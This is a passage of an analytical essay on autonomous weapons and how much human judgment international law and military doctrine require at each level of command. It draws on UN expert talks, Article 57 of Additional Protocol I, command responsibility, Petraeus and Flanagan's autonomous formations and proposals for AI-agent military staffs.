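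The requirement to anticipate effects may do more to limit how far up judgment can move. It applies to whoever is responsible for using the weapon. A lieutenant with six drones and a view of the town can probably foresee what they will do there. If the nearest human in the chain of command is a division commander with forty such groups, that person would need to foresee the effects of all forty. The draft names no level, but an army would find this condition harder to meet with each level it automated. In the draft's list of measures, this is only something states "should" ensure, but a separate clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as the laws of war require.

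The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They changed the December draft's definition of the weapon from a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components to a combination "operating together". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new phrase could cover much more. A military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station. In a network where sensors, analysis software and weapons exchange data, the looser wording could make each of them part of an autonomous weapon.

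The drones at the river can fly and fire without the brigade's planner, so under the older wording the planner would probably have stayed outside the definition. Under the new wording, a planner that feeds the drones targets or search areas might count as part of the weapon, and states might have to include it in their legal reviews. If states also keep the December draft's limit on changes to mission parameters, the planner could not redraw the search area across the hospital district without a person stepping in. That would close much of the gap in the US directive. However, the chair told delegates that the change of wording made no real difference, and Sari finds it unclear whether they intended the wider result.

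Governments also disagree about what the words on control require. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript from September 2026, records Russia agreeing that human control matters but wanting each state to decide its form. Austria complained in the same session that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. In another session transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey, a NATO member, said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a NATO army could endorse the text and keep automating its lower levels.

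Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. The existing treaty's members met in November to decide. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they agreed to start drawing up international rules and gave experts two years to write them, but left open whether the rules will be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Delegates who want the rules to name a level of command, or to require a person at every level, have until late 2028 to persuade the others.

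| Framework | What it grades or requires | Names a command level? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | How a person and a computer share a decision | No |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions | The same, graded separately for each function | No |
| Defense Science Board framework | Which mental work goes to people and which to computers | Partly: operator, team leader, mission commander |
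| NATO's AI principles | Judgment, care and clear human responsibility | No |
| British policy | Human involvement that suits the context | No |
| Australia's AI policy of 2026 | Lawfulness, values and proportionate controls | No |
| GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 | Human judgment and control under a responsible chain of command | No, though it requires a chain |

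## The view that a person must decide on each attack

Supporters of meaningful human control want human judgment kept as close to the target as possible. An army could automate its planning, but someone who understands what is about to happen would still have to decide on each attack. At the river, a person would judge each vehicle near the hospital before a drone struck it, even if software had planned the whole crossing.

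### What campaigners ask for

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic propose a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and allow other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control. The two groups prefer "control" to the US directive's "judgment" because control includes the physical act of stopping a weapon. For example, a colonel who can't reach the drones may judge that a strike is wrong but can't stop it.

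In a joint statement of September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control, according to The Cove, but they have not agreed on what "meaningful" means. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) quotes Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, is not really in control. By the second premise, the operator who accepts a list of twelve vehicles in four seconds would not really be in control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

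Campaigners mostly want to preserve what armies already do. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025) said that humans still made the final decisions on specific attacks. In March 2026, the group's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon memo on AI had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment, although the directive containing that requirement was still in force that summer.

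### A firefight in Afghanistan

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

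Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses this mistake to argue against handing such decisions to machines. He thinks AI might have helped him that day by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But he objects to using them in close combat on the ground, against enemies who hide among civilians.

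It is a strange story to choose for the purpose, because a well-trained human with good information made a mistake. It is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes than software would, and much better evidence for having somebody who answers for them. It also complicates the idea that the person closest to the target judges firsthand. Ramos was on the mountain, but he was acting on intercepts and on what his snipers and gunners told him. Even a platoon leader often judges from reports, though he knows the people making them and can ask them to look again.

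### What a person on the spot adds

People nearby may know things that nobody has put into a database. Ramos describes a child crouched by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers interpret the scene from behaviour and social cues, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doubts that more data will change this. He may be wrong, since software keeps getting better at interpreting scenes, but the argument does not depend on that prediction. Suppose a squad has watched the town since dawn and knows that the man who keeps walking to one of the armoured vehicles is a hospital porter taking fuel for the generator. A drone that arrives at noon identifies him as a crew member returning to his vehicle. Better software would not help much unless somebody had given it the squad's information.

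A person can also hold fire for a reason that no planner anticipated. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) recounts two cases from NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999. In one, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon into the woods. In the other, NATO aircraft had been attacking what appeared to be a military convoy when planners began to doubt this, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. The planners suspended the attack for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attack. The first case supports keeping a person near the target, but in the second the doubt came from planners further away, who knew how Yugoslav forces usually travelled.

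The argument from dignity would still apply if software never hit the wrong target. In Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it appears alongside the rights to life and to a remedy. On this argument, a weapon that kills a man because sensor readings match a profile treats him as an object, and his death ought to weigh on somebody who chose it. Heller (2023) replies that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. *Crimes of Dispassion* gives a reason to worry about using machines instead. It notes that systematic violence has marked colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, and argues that there should be limits to how systematic killing becomes. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers Heller directly, arguing that the objection holds even if a machine does not decide as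 a human does, because the machine takes over a role people had understood to rest on human judgment.

The dignity argument is hard to apply consistently. A colonel who releases drones against enemy soldiers does not consider any of them as an individual, but neither does an artillery officer who shells a trench from fifteen kilometres away. Anyone who accepts the artillery needs to explain why the drones are worse. The argument also doesn't settle which commander should decide, since a colonel watching a live picture could consider an enemy soldier as seriously as a sergeant could.

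The last reason is that somebody should answer for the result. Ramos could explain what he had heard and why he believed it, and his superiors could have retrained or relieved him. Software cannot accept blame, though it may keep a better record of what it did.

### The legal argument

The law of war limits attacks through three rules, set out in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even when the attack is lawful.

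The armoured vehicles at the river pass the test of distinction. Proportionality then depends on what destroying them would gain and how many patients the strike would likely hurt. Precaution might mean using a smaller warhead or waiting for the vehicles to move. Quéguiner gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots were told to attack city bridges lengthwise so that stray bombs would tend to fall into the river instead of on houses.

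Article 57(2) of the Protocol assigns the duties of checking the target and weighing the harm to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The ICRC reads this as requiring people to make judgments that fit the situation. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. But Jensen, a law professor who rejects the ICRC's reading, treats Article 57(2) as customary law that binds every state.

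These duties continue after the planning ends. Quéguiner writes that the attacker must update the information if time passes between the plan and the strike. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Quéguiner holds that this duty applies "at all operational levels" and personally binds the soldiers who carry out the attack. In his example, a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it. The driver must at least pause, because the planners may not have known the civilians were there.

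The strongest legal support for keeping a person near the target is the duty to stop an attack when danger to civilians becomes apparent. A colonel who approves a bridge strike at midnight cannot see who is under the bridge at dawn. An engineer could program a drone to stop when it detects civilians, but the drone has no legal duty to stop, and if nobody is watching, the danger may never become apparent to any person.

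Britain interprets the duty more narrowly. Its declaration on the Protocol, published by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, limits the duty to cancel to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, nobody has the duty any more if the drones lose contact after release. That makes sense for a gunner whose shell is already in the air, but less for an army that chose to send out drones for two hours with no way to recall them.

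Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which Quéguiner notes include troop movements as well as attacks. An army still has to take this care when it lets the brigade's planning software choose the crossing site and the route through the town, even though the software never fires a weapon.

### One attack or thirty?

Suppose the colonel releases the drones over the far bank for two hours, and they destroy thirty vehicles. If this counts as one attack, a person has decided on it, but if it counts as thirty, no one has decided on any of them individually. The Protocol describes an attack as an act of violence against the enemy but does not specify how long one can last or how many targets it can include.

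Ten states, including Britain, Germany and Australia, have declared that they measure military advantage from the attack "considered as a whole" and not from isolated parts (Gaudreau, 2003, *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*). Quéguiner explains the reasoning with the example of an army that must destroy every bridge over a river, because the enemy could cross on any bridge left standing. A pilot who weighed a single bridge against the nearby houses might think the strike disproportionate, even if the operation as a whole was not.

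A supporter of autonomous formations could say the same of the thirty vehicles, since clearing the far bank lets the brigade cross. But the planners in Quéguiner's example know where every bridge is and what surrounds it, so they can weigh the harm beforehand. The colonel cannot do that for a vehicle that parks beside the hospital ninety minutes after the release. The declarations cover how to measure the advantage, but they don't remove the duty to check each target or to stop when something changes. A favourable total could also hide one terrible strike. It therefore seems reasonable to count the thirty strikes as one human decision only if the colonel could foresee the targets and their surroundings well enough to weigh the harm.

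### Switzerland's battalion rule

States have argued before about which level of command these duties should bind. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, the Swiss delegation complained that "plan or decide upon" was ambiguous and feared it would burden junior soldiers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Jensen reports that delegations from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden voiced similar concerns.

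Most delegations disagreed. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says they wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where even junior officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The commentary concedes that the Swiss had a point, but answers that the high command must train junior officers well enough to make those decisions correctly.

Switzerland kept to its position when it ratified the Protocol in 1982, entering a reservation that Article 57(2) bound only "battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". If the brigade at the river had been Swiss, the article would have required the lieutenant colonels, but not the captains, to verify targets and weigh civilian harm. Gaudreau feared that the reservation greatly narrowed the range of people the article was meant to bind, but the Swiss lawyer Maurice Aubert defended it as fully justified. No other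 state formally objected. Switzerland withdrew the reservation on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005).

The episode supports the case for low-level judgment because the one state that formally limited the Article 57 duties to battalion level and above eventually dropped that limit. A captain who decides on an attack has duties under the article, and his colonel cannot take over all of them. But the delegates were debating whether the law should bind captains, and none of them proposed doing without captains. The article doesn't require an army to have a human decision-maker at every level.

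States can also reserve some decisions for senior commanders without excusing the junior ones. Britain has declared that it will directly attack certain protected installations, including dams and nuclear power stations, only with authorisation "at a high level of command". A British colonel who wanted to strike a dam upstream of the crossing would probably have to ask someone more senior, and the pilot would still have to abort if something looked wrong.

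### Command responsibility without a human subordinate

A commander who orders a war crime is directly responsible for it. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be liable for subordinates' crimes. The ICRC describes this as indirect responsibility, based on the commander's failure to act. The prosecution generally has to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish their crimes. It must also show that the commander knew about the crimes or, as the Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* put it, should have known "owing to the circumstances at the time".

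Suppose a captain tells the colonel that he means to shell the hospital, and the colonel does nothing. If the captain goes ahead, both can face trial. If software commands the company instead, the doctrine becomes hard to apply:

- Software has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for the colonel to answer for.
- Article 87 of the Protocol, on the duties of commanders, refers to members of the armed forces and other persons under their control, and software is neither.
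- A colonel may notice that a captain is angry or reckless, but a flaw in software might show up only in a test report that the colonel has never seen.
- The colonel can switch the software off but cannot punish it.

A colonel who releases drones knowing that they mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles could still be directly responsible. The case is harder when the colonel acts reasonably and the software does something that would have been a crime if a captain had done it. Campaigners call this the accountability gap.

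The gap is real but narrower than its name suggests. When people make honest mistakes in combat, as Ramos did, usually nobody is guilty of a crime either. Automation removes the possibility that a subordinate was guilty. In a brigade that has replaced every leader below the colonel, no subordinate leader can be guilty, and the colonel does not become guilty instead.

Laura Dickinson, whose work Jensen discusses, suggests relying more on administrative accountability, meaning military inquiries, sanctions and reforms. Investigators wouldn't have to prove criminal intent. They could look into the people who designed, tested and approved the software as well as the colonel who used it, and they could get the flaw fixed. But the armed forces would often be investigating themselves, and few families of the patients who died would feel that fixing the software was justice.

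### Replies from further up the chain

Jensen thinks campaigners misread the law. In his view, Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so software may one day do it as well or better. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly said in 2019 that human control can help protect civilians but is not "an end in itself". Jensen also denies there is an accountability gap, because "plan or decide" covers people at every level of command, including whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle.

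He is right that the law applies to many people. Quéguiner also finds as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain, down to the intelligence officers who supply bad information. But if ten people each did their part reasonably and the drones still hit the hospital, none of them may have broken their duties.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, challenges the idea that the person nearest the attack normally makes the judgment. In her example, an F-16 pilot flies to a target that a team including a lawyer has already checked. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Artillery crews often work in a similar way. If the law required the person who fires to judge each target independently, it would forbid much ordinary warfare. Campaigners can answer that people did judge this target, but earlier and farther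 from it. They can then keep the rule that a person must decide on each attack, but not the claim that this person must be the one closest to the target.

The campaign for meaningful human control has not settled which commander it means. Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, points out that a commander who sets the rules of engagement, one who orders a particular attack and the soldier who carries it out each exercise a different kind of control. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, thinks the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement process and stop fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

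If judgment can come earlier, a planner higher up could meet the legal duty by setting tight enough limits on time, place and target. Jensen cites a description of the Israeli Harpy NG, a drone that can circle for up to nine hours over an area a person has chosen and attack enemy radars there. A radar's signal reveals it, and in a remote area there may be few civilians nearby, so a planner at a distant headquarters might foresee the effects quite well. The effects of nine hours over the town would be harder to foresee, because people and vehicles move around. To protect the hospital, the planner might have to restrict the drones to a few vehicles for a few minutes while someone watched the street, and a person would then in effect be deciding on each attack again.

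## The view that the commander of an autonomous formation decides enough

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan argue in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that an officer can make the necessary judgments before sending out a group of autonomous machines, by setting what they may attack, where and for how long. On their view, the colonel at the river could set the limits at midnight, release the formation at four and stop watching the street. Software would then choose the vehicles, the routes and the moment to fire.

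### Jamming and speed

Crews in Ukraine launch an estimated 200,000 remotely piloted drones a month. Ukrainian operators now expect the enemy to jam or spoof the link to the pilot within minutes. More and more drones on both sides then switch to onboard software and continue until the link returns or the mission ends. If a person had to approve every strike, those drones would become useless just as they reached the enemy.

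Petraeus and Flanagan expect armies to go further and adopt what they call autonomy from launch. Machines with this autonomy would adapt to what they met, share information and choose among actions their commander had authorised, whereas a cruise missile flies a set route to a set place. Commanders would mass these machines in formations the size of a platoon or even a battalion, with aircraft, ground vehicles and boats working together.

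Their other reason is speed. They write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Today a staff works out strike options, a commander considers them and gives an order, and subordinates pass it on to the pilots. A formation that coordinates itself skips those steps and can act on an opportunity that would have passed before the order arrived.

Jamming and speed justify different amounts of autonomy. If jamming were the only problem, software would need to decide only while the link was down. The need for speed would justify letting it decide even when the colonel has a working link and is watching. Petraeus and Flanagan accept both arguments, though they want people to monitor the formation and to redirect it or call it off whenever communications allow.

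The evidence on jamming is much better than the evidence on speed. But autonomy isn't the only remedy for jamming, since both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. On speed, Petraeus and Flanagan cite no battle in which an autonomous formation beat a remotely piloted one, and by their own account such formations barely exist yet. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, single drones in Ukraine routinely recognise targets and get help with navigation, but an army also needs software that assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines and keeps track of them all, and that is still missing.

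### The assault near Kharkiv

Petraeus and Flanagan's main example from combat is an attack that people controlled throughout. In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade (Khartiia) attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry. The brigade's spokesman described "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment", according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders, while drones overhead watched, dropped bombs or flew into their targets. The attack destroyed the positions. Ukrainian infantry then took ground that, Petraeus and Flanagan report, Ukrainian forces still held in March 2026.

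The pilots sat in separate places, watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. The machines did not communicate with one another. An operations officer at brigade headquarters oversaw the assault, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*. The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* describes the assault as a test of whether several units could run such a mission together, with low expectations at first.

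Much of the public account comes from the brigade itself, which did not give the date or say which positions it had destroyed, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) noted. If the account is right, a brigade can keep its soldiers out of the first assault and still have people make the decisions. That counts against the claim that waiting for human approval loses battles, because people controlled every machine and the attack succeeded. Russian jamming brought down none of the machines, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. They would presumably answer that an army can't count on that every time.

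In an ordinary attack, sergeants and lieutenants would have decided on the spot what to do about each trench. In the assault near Lyptsi, pilots looking at screens and officers at a brigade headquarters made those decisions, even though no software had taken command.

### What the commander fixes in advance

Petraeus and Flanagan call this a problem of "command design". Commanders have to turn their intent into terms precise enough for a machine to carry out, and they do most of that work before launch. The table applies Petraeus and Flanagan's list to the river. The moving armour and the 500-metre rule come from their examples, and the other entries are illustrations.

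| What the commander fixes | What the colonel might order |
|---|---|
| What success looks like | No enemy armour reaches the landing points before the first battalion holds the far bank |
| Permitted actions | Strike, jam, lay smoke, reposition, pass targets to one another |
| Forbidden actions | No attacks on buildings or on people on foot |
| Area | A strip of the far bank three kilometres deep |
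| Time | 04:00 to 06:00 |
| Target types | Armoured vehicles moving towards the river |
| Conditions that need human confirmation | Any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school |
| Abort rules | Stop if the brigade's own troops enter the area early |
| Lost contact | Continue for twenty minutes, then return |
| Conditions nobody anticipated | Hold fire, pull back and report |

These limits give the hospital considerable protection. The armoured vehicles parked 200 metres from it are not moving towards the river, so the formation would not attack them. If they started to move, the drones would need a person's approval before firing. A person would therefore judge each attack in the most dangerous part of the town, much as campaigners want.

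But the formation needs a link to ask, and the argument began with the enemy cutting that link. If jamming starts at 04:10 and the vehicles move off at 04:15, the formation cannot get confirmation, so the colonel must decide beforehand whether silence means yes or no. If it means yes, the rule stops applying just when the colonel can no longer see the street. If it means no, the vehicles are safe within 500 metres of the hospital, and an enemy who realises this will park there and jam. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres, so one hospital and four schools could put nearly four square kilometres of a town off limits. Petraeus and Flanagan tell commanders to plan for lost contact but give no default for this case. Silence should mean no, at least in a town, and an army that adopts the rule should accept that it will sometimes lose a target.

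Some judgments remain with people however good the software becomes. Those that Petraeus and Flanagan name are when to escalate, how to engage populations, and whether a strike serves or undermines the political aim. At the river, people would decide whether to hit air-defence radars far behind the front, what to tell the town's residents, and whether destroying a few vehicles is worth the political damage from footage of a burning hospital.

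An army can fairly easily reserve decisions about escalation and dealings with a population, because they usually come up separately. Whether a strike serves the political aim is harder to reserve, because any strike may raise the question. The formation loses its speed if a person has to answer each time, but if the colonel answers once for a whole class of targets, nobody considers the one strike that turns out to matter. Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge that machine-speed exchanges could escalate without any commander's approval, but they keep these judgments for "commanders" without specifying a rank. A colonel can set an area and a time limit, but does not normally decide what serves a government's political aims.

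### Ekelhof and control before the trigger

Merel Ekelhof's work supports the idea that the last human decision can come well before a weapon fires. Her F-16 pilot, who bombs a target that others have already checked, illustrates this general pattern. Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces actually choose and attack targets.

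NATO's targeting doctrine divides that work into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance, the staff develops targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the results. People at several headquarters control parts of this process, and the pilot takes part only in the fifth phase. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) applies the same doctrine to autonomous weapons. Roorda concludes that a state could lawfully use them in many situations if it followed similar steps and people still decided when and how to use each system.

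The colonel who sets limits at midnight is doing the work of the earlier phases, so on this account human control remains after the drones leave. But it may be weaker than the control in Ekelhof's own example. In her case study for the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), she notes that the surroundings of even a planned target keep changing, so during the mission people still go through the steps used for fleeting targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An autonomous formation would take over most of those steps. The planners had also chosen a specific military compound as the F-16's target, whereas the colonel has chosen a type of vehicle and has not seen any of the individual ones.

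Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, call a Dutch version of the same idea overly permissive. In this version, the "wider loop", commanders exercise meaningful control while they plan. The paper also finds some rival formulas too restrictive and rejects any single formula for all weapons and uses. Rejecting a single formula seems right for the river, where the colonel's midnight limits might be enough for an open road but not nearly enough for the street outside the hospital.

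Spreading control also makes it harder to find a person who has enough of it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, treats distributed agency as a basic legal and ethical challenge, not just a technical problem that armies can solve. Suppose an intelligence officer supplies the map, a programmer defines "armoured vehicle", a lawyer approves the 500-metre rule and the colonel sets the hours. Each exercises some control, but none of them may know that the hospital moved across town last year and the map still shows its old building.

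### One level above the formation

In practice, this view puts the last human judgment one level above the formation. A captain sends a formation that replaces a platoon, while a colonel sends one that replaces a battalion, and no one below the colonel commands its machines. So "the commander of an autonomous formation" could be anyone from a company commander responsible for a few dozen machines to a brigade commander responsible for several hundred.

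US experiments have used far less autonomy than that. The Army's first robot platoon relied on human operators, and its ground robots could not go far from them. Young and Winstead report that range improved when a drone overhead relayed the signal. In exercises, the platoon's air section destroyed entire enemy platoons before any soldier fired a shot. But officers had trouble coordinating soldiers with the robots, even though people were steering the robots. Riflemen often opened fire before the robots could make first contact as planned. The platoon's radios could also jam one another, so commanders from platoon to brigade would have to include frequency management in their plans.

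Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* reports that the Army's first integrated platoons, due in 2027, would need more soldiers to steer robots at close range. Later versions, in development up to fiscal 2030, would have more autonomy, need fewer operators and carry out attacks as well as reconnaissance. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who directed the work, wanted redundant networks because "We don't want a robot wandering off the battlefield." He was trying to keep the link working, while Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to prepare for its loss. An army can do both, but if redundant networks work well, the jamming argument weakens.

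Newer plans place autonomous units at higher levels of command. In October 2026 the Army set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under a three-star general. *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that its first tasks include corps-level autonomous units for artillery and missile fire, watercraft, armoured reconnaissance and breaching obstacles. A memo described in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) also directs the Army to build autonomous capability into at least six kinds of formation, including aviation, armour and supply. A river crossing needs boats and breaching machines. If a corps lent them to the brigade, the colonel might release them under limits that a lieutenant general's staff had written.

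Above the Army, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the four-star headquarters is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

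The new command's approved mission is to work with the armed forces and industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers, although its name suggests a general directing robots in battle. The mission does not assign anyone the judgment over a particular attack. At the river, that judgment would presumably remain with the colonel or the general above. The new command could still affect it a great deal by deciding which limits a commander is able to set and what the machines do by default. In March, Petraeus and Flanagan complained that no major command was responsible for developing doctrine for autonomous formations. Livingstone (2026), in *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*, reports that Petraeus praised the new command in October but still wanted the US to prepare faster.

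### What the colonel cannot write down

Mission command relies on background knowledge that the captain and the colonel share but that no order contains. Critics doubt that anyone can write all of it out for a machine. Lindsay (2023), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. He expects armed forces to use AI more in settings that institutions have already made orderly. The far bank at five in the morning lacks that order.

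The table's limits can fail even if the software obeys every one of them. Suppose the crews of six armoured vehicles decide to surrender and drive towards the river with white sheets tied to their guns. They are still armoured vehicles moving towards the river, inside the area and before six o'clock, so the limits allow the software to attack them. A lieutenant would probably hold fire even without an order that covered surrender.

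Petraeus and Flanagan compare the process to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but they want far more rigorous planning because the machines are fast and may be out of reach. They say the commander must also specify what the machines do in conditions the commander did not anticipate. The colonel could order the formation to hold fire when it meets something unexpected, without having to imagine surrendering tanks. They would add preprogrammed fail-safes and a person who watches and can intervene whenever the link is up. They also want armies to teach officers how autonomous systems behave when sensors fail or events go beyond what was programmed.

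The fallback rule works well when the software can detect that something does not fit. A drone that has lost its position or detects an object it cannot classify can pull back. The surrendering column is more dangerous because it may look normal to software that checks for armour, direction and time. The software's confidence would then stay high, so the drones would attack without triggering the fallback rule. If the formation is very cautious, however, an enemy could easily halt it by faking a surrender.

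Better software may reduce the problem. Current language models can interpret a white flag, and a formation equipped with such a model might need far fewer explicit instructions than the table suggests. It would still lack anything the colonel learned after the jamming began, such as that the division now wants to capture the enemy's vehicles intact, but so would a human captain without a working radio. The objection is therefore strongest against formations that follow fixed rules among civilians, and much weaker against machines hunting radars in empty country, where fewer unwritten things matter.

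Their answer also depends on officers who can write such orders, and Petraeus and Flanagan concede that the US is not yet training them. The two wrote an article for The Hill in May, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), about the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare. Less than 2 percent of the money was for doctrine and integration, and Petraeus and Flanagan asked Congress to reserve at least 5 percent for doctrine, training and force design.

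## The view that software can do most staff work at every level

Today, before a colonel can set limits for an autonomous formation, a staff has to study the map, find the hospital and work out how long the boats will take. Some military writers would give most of that work to software in every headquarters and keep a commander to choose among the results.

### The Napoleonic staff and three replacements

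Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in the CSIS report *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025) that Napoleon would recognise a modern headquarters. French reformers of his time created the general staff, and Prussia refined it. Staffs still divide their work among numbered sections, such as 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations and 4 for logistics. As war grew more complicated, armies added people. Jensen calls this the "Napoleonic staff trap" in *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025). He and Strohmeyer think such staffs are too slow, and that China plans to attack the networks connecting them.

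They would replace most of a staff with AI agents and propose three designs, each based on the work of a sociologist:

- The Networked Staff keeps the sections but shrinks them. A small intelligence team works with an intelligence agent, which passes its estimate directly to the artillery section's agent. People review the agents' work before it reaches the commander.
- The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Several clusters of agents each write a whole plan within seconds, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans. One cluster might plan a defence while another plans a pre-emptive strike.
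- The Adaptive Staff has a small team working through a planning agent. Other agents keep adjusting the plan as supplies, losses and enemy movements change, and the commander steers.

A colonel with a Relational Staff might compare two complete river-crossing plans that no other officer in the headquarters had worked on. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a commander without enough experience and judgment would struggle to ask the agents the right questions.

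To compare the designs, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a library of more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine. The chatbots helped develop the designs, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and scored them against three Chinese campaigns. Officers discussed the output in three workshops of about ten people each.

| Design | Blockade | Missile and air strikes | Landing | Average of the three |
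|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.23 |

The report gives the Adaptive Staff an overall score of 4.39, which does not match its scenario scores, but the design ranks first either way. A bigger problem is that the chatbots graded written descriptions that chatbots had helped write. No headquarters tried the designs, and the chatbots did not score a traditional staff, so the report has no comparison to support its finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations." Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and ask for several years of wargames.

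They also make an exception to their ranking. They think the human switchers of a Relational Staff could stop a local clash from growing in the tense first days of a blockade, as Soviet submarine commanders did by holding back during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supported their report. Strohmeyer also directs work on agentic warfare at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon.

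### Plans that a commander cannot explain

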